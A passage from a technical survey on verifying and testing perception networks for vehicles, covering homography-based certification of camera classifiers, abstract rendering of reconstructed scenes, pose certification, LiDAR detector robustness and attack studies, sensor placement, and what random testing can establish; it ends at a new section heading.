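LiDAR distance measurements show a sign's outline but not what is printed on it, so systems usually read signs with a camera. A proof about a neural network that classifies camera images has to start from how each pixel changes when the camera moves. For a flat object, one formula gives that change exactly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to verify sign and runway classifiers for cameras that turn or move.

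As in 3DCertify, each proof starts from one correctly labelled example, here a photo of a sign, and shows that the label stays the same over the whole range of movement.

### From a camera movement to a pixel

The formula is

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K₀⁻¹.

The homography H is a 3-by-3 matrix that maps the position of each point on the sign in the first image to its position in the second.

| Part | Meaning |
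|---|---|
| K₀⁻¹ | Turns a pixel of the first image into a direction in space, using the focal length f and the image centre (x_c, y_c), both in pixels |
| R, t | The rotation and the shift that convert the first camera's coordinates into the second's |
| n, d | The plane of the sign: its points X satisfy nᵀX + d = 0, where n has length 1 and d is the distance to the first camera, up to its sign |
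| K | Turns the result back into a pixel, after division by depth |

A point X on the sign has coordinates RX + t in the second camera's frame. Every point on the sign satisfies nᵀX = −d, so t equals −t nᵀX/d, and RX + t becomes (R − t nᵀ/d)X. A single matrix can therefore convert the coordinates of every point on the sign, but only because the sign is flat.

Suppose the sign is 10 metres ahead, facing the camera, and the camera moves 1 metre forward. The bracket leaves the first two coordinates unchanged and multiplies the third, the depth, by 0.9. Dividing by the depth then makes the sign 11% larger in the image.

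If the camera only rotates about its own centre, t is 0 and the formula no longer depends on the plane. Then H = K R K⁻¹ holds for any scene, flat or not, because the rotation causes no parallax.

Now let the camera yaw, or turn sideways, by an angle ψ. To fill in the pixel (u, v) of the new image, the program looks up where it came from in the old one:

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)
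v₀ = y_c + f · (v − y_c) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

Take an image of 30 by 30 pixels with its centre at (15, 15) and a focal length of 50 pixels, and follow the pixel (20, 25). The old position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones. Suppose the old image is black (0) up to column 22 and white (1) from column 23:

| Yaw | Old position | New brightness |
|---|---|---|
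| 0° | 20.00, 25.00 | 0 |
| 1° | 20.88, 25.02 | 0 |
| 3° | 22.66, 25.07 | 0.66 |
| 5° | 24.46, 25.13 | 1 |

The pixel stays black until 2.26°, brightens, and is white from 3.38° onwards.

### Bounds that hold at every angle

For a yaw between 0° and 5°, a bounding box would only limit this pixel to values between 0 and 1. Durand and colleagues instead use lines that can slope, two for the lower limit and two for the upper. The lower limit could be the larger of 0 and a line that rises from 0 at 2.26° to 1 at 5°. The upper limit could be the smaller of 1 and a line that rises from 0 at 0° to 1 at 3.38°. The area between these limits is 39% of the box's area. Because the lines for all pixels depend on the same angle, they also preserve some of the links between pixels, as 3DCertify's lines do between points.

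A real photo gives a much more irregular curve, and the program has to find the lines from samples. Durand and colleagues adapt a procedure that Batten and colleagues published in 2024 for two-dimensional changes such as rotating a picture. The procedure splits the range of angles in two, computes the pixel's value at sample angles, and fits a line just below the samples in each half. The curve may dip below the line between samples, so the limit is unsound at this stage.

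The Lipschitz step repairs it. Let J(ψ) be the lower limit minus the true brightness, which is positive wherever the limit is wrong. A Lipschitz constant L for J is a number such that J never changes by more than L per degree. Between two samples ψ₁ and ψ₂, J can therefore be at most

½ · [J(ψ₁) + J(ψ₂) + L · (ψ₂ − ψ₁)].

In the example, the old position moves by at most 0.90 pixels per degree, the brightness changes by at most 1 per pixel, and the sloping line rises by 0.36 per degree. Multiplying the first two rates and adding the third gives L = 1.27. If J is −0.02 at two samples 0.1° apart, it can't exceed 0.043 between them. Halving the gap lowers this bound to 0.012. The program keeps halving gaps until no bound exceeds the worst violation found by more than a tolerance ε. It then lowers the line by that violation plus ε, which makes the limit sound.

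The result is valid only if L is large enough, because a line lowered by too little can still cross the curve. In April 2026 Durand and colleagues listed a correction to their code, which had left the line's slope out of the constant. With that error, L in the example would have been 0.90, and the bound on J 0.025 instead of 0.043. Another error may remain. For sideways movement, the printed rate of change contains y_c/f, but their matrix gives y_c divided by the camera's height. If the code has the same error, the limits for that movement are unreliable.

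The headline gains are up to 89% less computing time and up to 7% tighter bounds than the earlier procedure:

| Test | Time before (seconds) | Time after (seconds) | Area between limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5° | 87.6 | 7.0 | 0.6% smaller |
| Small photos, 5° | 910.3 | 98.7 | 1.0% smaller |
| Digits, 20° | 90.3 | 36.2 | 5.6% smaller |
| Small photos, 20° | 891.0 | 530.9 | 7.3% smaller |

The large saving in time comes with small rotations, and the tighter bounds come with large ones. All four tests rotate a flat picture because the earlier procedure can't handle perspective. They therefore don't measure the gain for a camera that yaws or moves.

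### What the benchmark networks withstood

Durand and colleagues then tested networks from the verification competition, using 100 images each of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). A case counts as certified if the label is correct and provably stays the same over the whole range:

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | Small photos | Road signs |
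|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The poor results in the road-sign column show little about camera movement, because the network would fail almost any robustness test. It is a binarized network that classifies only 81.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier timed out on 178 of the 600 sign cases. Kaulen and colleagues report results from the 2025 competition for this network and two similar ones, on 45 tasks that alter pixels slightly without moving anything. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a wrong label in 43 of the tasks and proved none robust. There were nine tasks for each of five sizes of change, so at least seven of the nine with the smallest change failed.

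The three rows for movement in metres have a different problem, because their formulas place the pictured object on the ground, with the camera looking horizontally above it. That suits a road marking or a runway. When a camera moves sideways past an upright sign that faces it, the whole sign shifts in one direction across the image, but in these tests the top half of the image shifts one way and the bottom half the other. The 83% for sideways movement therefore doesn't measure robustness to driving past an upright object. The rows for rotation aren't affected, because they don't depend on which plane the object lies in.

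Turning the camera also brings into view scenery that the original photo doesn't contain. The tests fill the missing area with black. With the focal length used above, a yaw of 5° leaves nearly 5 of 30 columns to fill. When Durand and colleagues filled them by repeating parts of the photo instead, the certified share of small photos at 2.5° rose from 34% to 42%. At 5° it hardly changed, and the certified share of road signs stayed at zero. None of these fillings matches what a camera would see, so a proof for a real vehicle should start from a photo wider than the network's input.

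The angles are only nominal because the lens used for the photos is unknown and the handwritten digits have no associated camera, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave reasonable movements. The share of digits certified under yaw falls from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. As with 3DCertify, the lines fit badly over wide ranges, and splitting the ranges would help.

### A runway seen from the air

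Their practical case is a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, to help decide whether to continue the approach. The images are 32 by 32 pixels. The network was wrong on 62 of 656 test images, although the data set leaves out the hardest cases, in which the runway covers between 1 and 25 pixels. For images it classified correctly, the results were:

| Movement | Certified |
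|---|---|
| Shifts of up to 10 cm | 16% |
| Rotations of up to 1° | 1% |

Durand and colleagues conclude that robustness to camera motion is hard to achieve even for a simple classifier. The 16% is worth examining because 10 centimetres is a tiny shift for an aircraft. At 100 metres above the ground, moving that far sideways shifts the image by at most 0.016 pixels, which changes any pixel by at most 1.6% of the full brightness range.

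The tolerance ε may explain much of the result. It was 0.01 in the benchmark tests, so the limits on each pixel included slack of at least 1% of the brightness range above and below. If the runway test used the same value, this slack is about as large as the effect of the movement. The verifier allows every pixel to vary independently within the slack, which could easily cause a network not trained for robustness to misclassify the image. Running the classifier on images from many positions within the 10 cm would show how many of the other 84% are real errors.

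The method assumes that the object is flat, that nothing blocks the view of it, and that the lens distortion is known and has been removed. It also creates every new view by resampling the original photo. A real camera records finer detail as it moves closer to a sign, but resampling only enlarges the blur in the original photo. This difference matters little when the camera moves a few centimetres, but it matters a good deal over the tens of metres from which a driver first sees a sign.

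### Ranges of a few micrometres

The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2025 competition also uses a moving camera, but indoors. According to Kaulen and colleagues, its networks sort objects into 20 classes from colour images of 32 by 56 pixels. The camera moves along one axis or turns about another. For each range of camera motion, the benchmark's designers projected a dense, coloured point cloud of the room into the image and recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel across the range. The tools received these limits as input, so their proofs cover only the step from pixels to label.

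| Tool | Proved robust | Wrong label found |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 97 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 5 |
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 |
| NNV | 93 | 2 |
| CORA | 92 | 5 |
| nnenum | 50 | 1 |

The ranges are very small, typically 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees either way, which makes the results on the 100 tasks less impressive than they look. A car at 50 km/h covers the full 20 micrometres in 1.4 millionths of a second, and it would take 50,000 such ranges to cover one metre. The 5° ranges of Durand and colleagues are ten thousand times wider than the rotation ranges here.

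The table also contains a contradiction, because no tool can prove 97 tasks robust if five have a wrong label. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples work on one computer and fail on another because of rounding. When they allowed for a rounding error of one millionth, they counted two of PyRAT's proofs as incorrect. Even with ranges this small, some networks were so close to changing their classification that rounding determined the outcome.

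### Enclosing every view of a reconstructed scene

A single photo isn't enough for scenes with depth, so *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a 3D reconstruction made from many photos and computes limits on every pixel's value over a range of camera positions. The reconstruction consists of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that each have a centre, shape, colour and opacity. A scene can contain hundreds of thousands of them.

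To draw a picture, a program converts the splats to the camera's coordinates and flattens each one into an ellipse on the image. It then computes how strongly each ellipse covers each pixel and blends the colours from front to back. Existing software can compute linear bounds for most of this arithmetic, but two steps needed new methods.

The first is matrix inversion. A splat covers the pixel at position p with strength

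a = o · exp(−½ (p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ)),

where o is its opacity, μ the centre of its ellipse and Σ a 2-by-2 matrix that describes the ellipse's shape. When the camera moves, Σ varies, and the program has to bound its inverse. The textbook formula divides by the determinant of Σ, which is close to zero for a long, thin ellipse. In one example from Li and colleagues, the entries of Σ vary by little more than 1%, but the bounds on one entry of the inverse run from 38 to 52.

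They avoid dividing by an uncertain number. They choose a fixed matrix Σ₀ in the middle of the range, invert it once to get M, and write the difference as D = Σ₀ − Σ. Then

Σ⁻¹ = M · (I + DM + (DM)² + (DM)³ + …),

where I is the identity matrix. This needs only addition and multiplication. If r, the size of DM, is below 1 and the series stops after the k-th power, the error is at most the size of M times rᵏ⁺¹/(1 − r). For r = 0.1 and k = 3, that is about 0.0001 times the size of M. In a small test, the textbook formula gave bounds 1.22 wide and the series 0.70, while the true width was about 0.66.

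Thin splats still loosen the bounds, so Li and colleagues retrained one scene with a penalty on them. The bounds became much tighter, but the proof then applies to a reconstruction adjusted to make verification easier, and someone has to check that it still resembles the real place.

The second hard step is sorting the splats by depth. Suppose two white splats lie on one line of sight, at 5 and 6 metres, and cover a pixel with strengths 0.8 and 0.5. The front one contributes 0.8 and lets through 0.2 of the light from behind it, so the brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the camera can move forwards or backwards by up to a metre, the depths range from 4 to 6 metres and from 5 to 7 metres, and a program that treats them separately can't determine which splat is in front. It has to allow either strength wherever one appears in the formula, which gives a brightness between 0.6 and 1.2, although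 brightness can't exceed 1.

Li and colleagues replace the sorted list with a test, for each pair, of whether splat j is in front of splat i. The result depends on the difference between their depths, which here is always 1 metre, so the program can determine the order and recover 0.9 exactly. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of splats.

When a camera turns, two splats can actually swap places, which makes a pixel's colour jump. Any range of camera angles that includes the swap must allow both colours, however narrow the range is, much as a LiDAR tile must allow both readings of a beam at the edge of a sign.

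### Results for classifiers and pose estimators

In a later paper with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) connected these pixel limits to networks. They moved a camera in a full circle around an object, divided the circle into thousands of pieces and tried to prove a classifier correct on each. They also used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a network supplies the colour and density at every point in space.

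| Object and scene model | Distance | Pieces | Correct in sampling | Certified | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 40 m | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 |
| Car, splats | 8 m | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 |
| Truck, splats | 4 m | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 |
| Airplane, NeRF | 40 m | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 |
| Car, NeRF | 4 m | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 |

The result is an error map whose only axis is the camera's angle. The true share of error-free pieces lies between the share certified as error-free and the share where sampling found no errors. For the car made of splats, at least 3.7% of the pieces contain a real error on the rendered images, and another 19.6% are unsettled. For the truck, 40% are unsettled.

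Each of the 62,832 pieces spans 0.0057°, so the camera moves less than a millimetre around the car in each one. Together the pieces form a full circle, which makes them far more useful than MetaRoom's isolated ranges. But adding 100 steps of camera height would increase the time from 14.7 hours to two months.

Ji and colleagues also tested networks that estimate where an object is relative to the camera. They required an error below 20% of the true value:

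| Object and scene model | Distance | Range of movement | Correct in sampling | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 174.4 m | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% |
| Truck, splats | 7.8 m | 1 m | 37.6% | 22.2% |
| Airplane, NeRF | 40 m | 20 m | 46.7% | 37.2% |
| Truck, NeRF | 8 m | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% |

In the last row, the proof decides nearly every case that sampling leaves undecided. However, the tolerance is large. If it applies to distance, it allows an error of 1.6 metres for a truck 8 metres away, too much for parking or stopping close behind it. For object detectors, between 42.4% and 80.4% of the pieces were certified, but the test only required a confident bounding box and did not check its position.

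The pixel limits could be tighter. In a scene with a toy bulldozer and a camera turning by 0.1 radians (5.7°), the mean gap between the upper and lower colours was 0.51 for splats, out of a possible 1.73, while sampling found a gap of 0.22. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the over-approximation error of up to 3% reported in the paper's abstract.

A more basic limit is that Ji and colleagues assume the reconstruction is accurate. Their quality scores imply that a typical pixel differs from the photo by 4.5% of the brightness range in the car scene and 5.8% in the truck scene. Proofs of robustness on photos of this kind often cover changes of less than 1%. A certificate for the reconstructed car therefore doesn't extend to photos of the real car unless the proof adds the reconstruction error to the pixel limits, and most of the pieces would probably fail with that error added.

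The same method can bound changes in the scene as well as in the camera. Li and colleagues moved two trees by up to a metre and varied their colour and opacity. Object shape could be added to the state space in the same way. The tree tests covered only the image, without a classifier.

### Finding the camera from a known sign

All the methods so far take a range of positions and analyse what the network does there. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) instead start with one image and the exact geometry of a target, such as a stop sign or the standard markings on a runway, and compute a set of poses (positions and orientations) that must contain the camera's true pose.

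Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels views a 75 cm wide stop sign head-on, and only the distance is unknown. At 10 metres, the sign is 37.5 pixels wide in the image. If the measured width may be off by one pixel either way, the distance must lie between 9.74 and 10.27 metres. At 20 metres, the same pixel error gives a range of 19.0 to 21.1 metres, which is four times as wide.

Ladner and colleagues do this for all six numbers that describe a pose. Before the journey, they divide the possible poses into boxes and compute every pixel that the target could cover for each box. When an image arrives, the program discards each box whose pixels don't contain the whole target. A distant sign can pass this test for a nearby pose, because it is small enough in the image to fit inside the region that a nearby sign would cover. So the program also compares the target's corners with the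 positions that each box allows, and trims away poses that don't fit. The corner limits and the pose share the same variables, so limiting a corner also limits the pose.

Computing the set of poses needs no neural network, and the result is specific to the current image, unlike the worst-case limit for Yang and Rinard's road-camera network. If no box of poses remains, the image doesn't fit the assumptions, so an empty set serves as a warning.

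Those assumptions are strict. The images come from an event-based camera, which responds to changes in brightness, and every pixel is either on or off. In a clean image, only the target's pixels are on. Any departure from this counts as noise, and the guarantee holds only if the number of wrong pixels stays within a chosen limit. Noise must also never switch off pixels along the target's edge, as a branch across the sign would. Because a camera on a moving vehicle detects edges throughout the scene, another program has to isolate the sign first, and the guarantee depends on that program.

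### What each method has to know, and what a LiDAR could use

| Method | Knowledge of the scene | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Durand and colleagues | One photo, the lens and, if the camera moves, the plane of the object | The label of that object over a range of poses |
| MetaRoom | A dense, coloured point cloud of the room | The label over a minute range of poses |
| Ji and colleagues | A full 3D reconstruction from many photos | The output of a network over a path or circle |
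| Ladner and colleagues | The exact shape of one target, and the lens | The camera's pose, for one image |

The homography has a simple LiDAR counterpart, the formula for where a beam meets the plane of the sign. Sloping lines would bound the measured distance well while the beam stays on the sign, but the Lipschitz step fails at the sign's edge. A camera image spreads an edge over about a pixel, which limits how fast the brightness changes, but a LiDAR reading jumps when the beam leaves the sign, so no finite L exists. A verifier would have to split the range at each jump, as with the turning cube.

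Abstract rendering would need a different final step to compute the distance a beam measures, because it blends everything along a line of sight. If a splat at 10 metres covers 80% of a pixel and a wall at 30 metres fills the rest, blending the distances gives 14 metres, where there is no surface. Its pairwise comparisons would still help establish which surface a beam hits first, but Ji and colleagues tested only cameras.

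The approach of Ladner and colleagues carries over most easily, because when Tiler checks inputs during driving, it already searches for tiles whose bounding boxes contain the scan. If the boxes are correct and the noise stays within its margin, the true state must lie in one of those tiles. The search therefore gives a certified set of positions. If all the tiles found belong to the same shape, it also identifies the sign without using the network.

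This might be fast enough to use on the road. Checking all the tiles of the coarse sign map would take about 0.02 seconds at the speed of the full search for the road camera, whose inputs are the same size. At long range, where the boxes of squares and circles can overlap, the check would sometimes return both shapes, which would signal that the vehicle has to drive closer to tell them apart.

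## Full-size LiDAR detectors and failure maps drawn by testing

A full-size LiDAR detector takes in a scan of a whole street, often with more than 100,000 points. Such detectors are too large for Tiler's solvers and take a lot of computation to certify with COMMIT, so engineers usually map their failures by testing. They choose what to vary, such as the distance to a car, the damage to a scan or the position of the sensor. Then they run the detector on many simulated or altered scans and chart where it fails.

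Most of these studies measure average precision (AP). With a lower score threshold, a detector finds more of the real objects but also produces more false alarms. AP averages the share of the detector's boxes that are correct over the range from finding few objects to finding all of them, so a perfect detector gets 100%. The mean AP over several object classes is called mAP.

### Damaging recorded objects

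Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, tested six detectors on scans from KITTI: PointPillars, SECOND, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Part-A² and VoxSeT. They ran each detector on the unaltered scans, then changed the points inside every box it had predicted. The number of points changed was 25% or 50% of those in the box, and the kind of change depended on the level:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
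| 1 | Shift random points slightly in random directions |
| 2 | Shift random points towards the centre of the box |
| 3 | Shift the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | Add or remove points at random |
| 5 | Add or remove points at the outer edge |

On unaltered scans, the mAP ranged from 66.7% for PointPillars to 74.0% for Part-A². Level 1 made hardly any difference. With half the points changed, the mAP fell to about three quarters of its original value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. No detector design was clearly more robust than the others.

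The failures cluster on pedestrians, probably because a pedestrian reflects the fewest beams. Pedestrians already had the lowest AP on unaltered scans, between 51% and 60%, compared with 80% to 86% for cars.

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari intend each level to demand more robustness than the one before, but with 25% of the points changed, three of the detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4. The drop in mAP from level 1 to level 2 is also hard to interpret, because it may come from the distance the points move rather than the direction. At level 1, a point moves by at most 1% of the box's diagonal, or about 4.5 cm for a typical car, while at level 2 it can move all the way to the centre, which may be two metres away.

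Many of the altered scans could not come from a real sensor. A LiDAR beam has a fixed direction, so an error in the measured distance moves a point along its beam. Levels 2 and 3 move points sideways off their beams and into the body of the car, where no beam reaches. Removing points is more realistic. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari give the example of a leaf that hides half a car. Their results show how robustness varies with the kind and amount of damage, but not the positions from which a detector fails.

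### Attacks that use the detector against itself

The changes in Hi-ALPS follow a fixed procedure, whereas *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses attacks in which the most harmful changes are chosen by examining the network. The study ran five attacks on two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. The scans came from nuScenes and Waymo, two large collections of recorded street scenes.

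The table gives the share of its original AP that each detector lost on nuScenes. "People" stands for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Points added: cars | Points added: people | Points shifted: cars | Points shifted: people | Points removed: cars | Points removed: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 85.4% | 36.5% | 10.0% | 23.9% | 25.9% | 17.7% |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2% | 54.8% | 20.2% | 38.9% | 24.6% | 41.1% |
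| CenterPoint | 3.9% | 21.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8% | 31.8% | 38.9% | 81.5% | 20.6% | 34.8% |

The first two detectors sort points into tall vertical columns, called pillars, and are most vulnerable to attacks that add points. The other two sort them into small 3D cells, called voxels, and are most vulnerable to attacks that shift points. Chandorkar and colleagues attribute this difference to the finer detail that voxel detectors rely on. But they also chose the attacks so that every detector would face at least one suited to its expected weakness, so the pattern is partly a result of that choice.

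They conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as older ones, but their own figures show improvement for cars, though not for people. On cars, under the attack that hurts each design most, FocalFormer3D lost 38.9% compared with 65.5% for CenterPoint, and PillarNeSt lost 32.2% compared with 85.4% for PointPillars.

Chandorkar and colleagues also sorted the objects by distance, into bands of up to 20 metres, 20 to 35 metres, and 35 to 50 metres. Near objects were harder for most attacks to hide, as expected, because they return more points. But when the attack shifted points or disturbed the network's internal features, near objects were about as vulnerable as distant ones. When a detector still found an object, it often got the heading wrong, which matters because a vehicle uses the heading of other cars to predict where they will go.

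For most attacks, changing an object's inner points did about as much damage as changing its outer points. This casts doubt on the Hi-ALPS ranking, which assumes that the outer points matter most.

The fifth attack, LiDAttack, works without access to the network and reduced the detectors' AP on nuScenes by at most 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors resist attacks of this kind. However, Hi-ALPS also works without access to the network, and its larger changes halved the mAP, so a detector's resistance depends heavily on how much the attacker may change.

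### Searching a simulated scene

A simulator can vary the scene itself. In *Simulation-based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, Patel and Jung (2025) used CARLA to build a case from SOTIF, the branch of safety engineering that deals with the limits of working systems. A vehicle follows a car travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway. The car ahead changes lanes, revealing another car travelling at 60 km/h, which the LiDAR has to detect in time for the vehicle to brake.

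Patel and Jung ran this scene in seven kinds of weather, each at noon, sunset and night. They tested seven detectors trained on KITTI on the 547 frames from these 21 settings. Three of the detectors found 46% to 52% of the cars at an IoU threshold of 0.3, and 29% to 37% at a threshold of 0.5.

Their AP figures can't all be right. They calculate AP from both 11 and 40 levels of recall, the share of real objects found, and the two results can't differ by much for the same detections. At moderate difficulty, the 40-level figure for PointPillars is 91.0%, so the 11-level figure must be at least 82.7%, but the published one is 76.9%. For PV-RCNN, the 40-level figure is 82.2%, so the 11-level figure can be at most 83.8%, but the published one is 88.1%. PointPillars scores highest on the 40-level figures and PV-RCNN on the 11-level ones, so these results don't support a ranking.

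The study also doesn't show where the detectors fail, because Patel and Jung pool the results from all the weather settings. Each setting supplied about 26 frames, so a detector that missed every car in one setting would have lost less than five points of overall recall. CARLA's weather settings don't affect its standard LiDAR, which has a separate setting for signal loss in the air. Unless Patel and Jung adjusted that too, the detectors received nearly the same point clouds in all weather settings.

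A more useful map of this scene would plot detection against the distance at which the slow car comes into view. The vehicle gets 4.2 metres closer to the car in each half-second between frames, so a few missed frames could leave too little distance to brake.

Tools for drawing such maps date from around 2019. Scenic, a programming language by Fremont and colleagues, lets an engineer describe a type of scene in a few lines, such as a car parked at a slight angle to the kerb, and then generates random examples. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same group, connects these descriptions to a simulator and can steer the search towards scenes where the system performs badly. At about the same time, Hamdi and Ghanem rendered 3D objects from many directions and charted how an image classifier's confidence in the right label varied with viewing angle. Their charts resemble the sign classifier's error map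 but come from sampled views instead of proofs.

### Moving the sensor

The position of the sensor can also be an axis of the map. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Multi-LiDAR Placement on Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, placed four LiDARs with 16 beams each on the roof of a simulated car. They kept the traffic scenarios the same for every layout, and trained the detectors afresh on each. Some of the resulting APs were:

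| Detector and objects | Stacked in the centre | In a line | Pyramid | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, cars | 38.5% | 48.3% | 44.3% | 47.5% |
| PointRCNN, vans and cyclists | 31.4% | 28.0% | 27.1% | 30.9% |
| PV-RCNN, cars | 52.2% | 55.5% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| PV-RCNN, vans and cyclists | 40.1% | 39.1% | 40.3% | 42.9% |

Stacking the sensors in the centre lowered PointRCNN's score on cars by almost ten points but gave its best result on vans and cyclists. When Hu and colleagues slightly tilted the side sensors of the pyramid, PointRCNN's AP on cars fell from 44.3% to 36.9%.

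The differences were smaller in *Is Your LiDAR Placement Optimized for 3D Scene Understanding?* by Li, Kong and colleagues (2024). In clear conditions, three detectors' AP on cars varied by only three to four points across seven common layouts and one optimised layout. Simulated fog had a much larger effect, cutting CenterPoint's AP with the central layout from 55.8% to 23.2%.

In simulated snow, the AP of BEVFusion-L, another detector, ranged from 5.2% to 27.0% depending on the sensor layout. The central layout gave the highest AP. The optimised layout from Li and colleagues gave only 15.9%, although they state that it consistently performs best in adverse conditions. A manufacturer who chose a layout from tests in clear weather could therefore end up with one that performs poorly in snow.

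The detectors in these studies were trained and tested on the same layout, so the results measure how much useful information each layout provides. A manufacturer who puts an existing detector on a new vehicle faces a harder problem, because the sensor layout may differ from the one the detector learned from. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025), which contrasts cars with one roof sensor and buses with sensors at their corners, describes the resulting loss of accuracy as often severe.

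A 2025 competition tested detectors on LiDAR placements they had not met in training. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 60.5% for the baseline detector and 78.4% for the winner. The gain is 18 points, or 30% relative, though Kong and colleagues call it an 18% relative improvement. The winner's average heading error was 76°, worse than the baseline's 67°, and no entry got below 60°. The ranking by mAP does not show these errors. Since they are large in every entry, they may partly reflect a problem with the data.

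Simple geometry predicts where some changes of sensor position will cause problems. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compared roadside sensors at heights of 1.5 and 2.5 metres. The number of points on distant cars barely changed, but the radius of the blind area around the sensor grew in proportion to the sensor's height. If the lowest beam points 24.8° downwards, as in the simulations by Li and colleagues, the radius grows from 3.2 to 5.4 metres. Beams from the higher sensor also reach the ground closer behind a car.

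Turning a LiDAR shifts distant objects the most. If the sensor points 3° to the side of where the software assumes, a car 100 metres ahead appears 5.2 metres out of place, more than a lane's width. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, found that such an error clearly lowered the accuracy of four detectors on nuScenes, while turning the camera by the same angle made little difference. A proof that assumes the mounting angle is correct doesn't cover this error, so the angle needs to be a variable in the state space.

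With several sensors, each position and angle adds another variable, and a full map soon becomes impractical. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered the same scenes from 14 camera arrangements. They combined differences in position, direction, field of view and number of cameras into a single distance between any two arrangements. This distance correlated strongly with the accuracy a detector lost when it moved to a new arrangement. An engineer could use this distance to decide which arrangements to test first.

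### What 300 tests establish

Suppose an engineer picks 300 positions at random in one cell of a map, and the detector is right at all of them. If it failed on 1% of the cell, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the detector fails on at most about 1% of the cell. In general, the upper limit p after n tests without a failure satisfies

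(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which makes p roughly 3/n. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. If three of the 300 tests fail, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

A proof, such as the one for a green tile on the sign map, leaves no failures in the region it covers if its assumptions hold. Suppose that in the map's nearest tile, which is 0.25 units deep, the network misreads the sign only within a strip of distances 0.001 units wide. The strip covers 0.4% of the tile, so 300 random tests have a 30% chance of missing it, but a sound verifier could never pass the tile.

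In ordinary driving, such a strip may hardly matter, because few scans will fall inside it. But the 1% limit does not bound the risk from an adversary, who can search for the worst point and arrange for the vehicle to encounter it. The small random shifts at level 1 of Hi-ALPS hardly affected any detector, but when Chandorkar and colleagues used an attack to choose the shifts, CenterPoint lost 65.5% of its AP on cars. The two studies used different scans and sizes of shift, so the comparison is rough.

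The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. If 1,000 cells each had a failing share of 1%, about 49 of them would pass all 300 tests. The coarse sign map has 16,200 tiles. For a map with that many cells, 95% confidence that every cell meets the 1% limit requires 1,263 tests per cell. That is about 20 million tests, which would take about 12 days at 20 runs a second.

The formula assumes independent random tests. Frames recorded half a second apart on the same drive are too similar to count as independent, so 300 of them provide much weaker evidence than 300 separate scenes. Guided searches like VerifAI's don't meet the assumption either. They usually find failures sooner, but when they find none, the formula can't be used to put a limit on the share of cases that fail.

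### The case for testing

With 300 random tests, the limit is 1% however many variables a cell has, whereas each extra variable multiplies the number of tiles in a proved map. An engineer who only needs a chart of distance and angle can choose the sensor's height, the weather and everything else at random for each test. The limit then applies to the mix of conditions tested, so that mix should resemble the conditions on the road.

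Tests can also run the vehicle's exact software, including its rounding, preprocessing and the step that removes duplicate boxes. Proofs often have to omit such parts, as Lorenz and colleagues did with the T-Nets in PointNet.

Tests can also use a more detailed sensor model than Tiler's. Li and colleagues simulated fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, interference between sensors and missing echoes. A test needs only a realistic example of each effect, whereas a proof would need a reliable limit on it. Recorded scans need no sensor model, but they cover only situations that someone has driven through.

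Random tests can even expose a mistake in a proof, such as the missed corner in Tiler's bounding boxes. That mistake affects about a twentieth of the positions in the tile worked through earlier, so an engineer who simulated scans from 300 random positions in that tile would find about 15 that fall outside its box.

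## A LiDAR racing car: from errors that depend on position to a proof about driving

An error map shows where perception fails, but not whether the vehicle then crashes. A wrong reading in the middle of a wide road may do no harm, because the next reading corrects the steering, but the same reading beside a wall can cause a crash. To distinguish these cases, a proof has to cover the whole loop, in which the scan determines the steering, the steering moves the vehicle, and the new position produces the next scan. Researchers have worked on such closed-loop proofs mainly with small robots and a one-tenth-scale racing car.

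### Dividing the floor by what each beam hits

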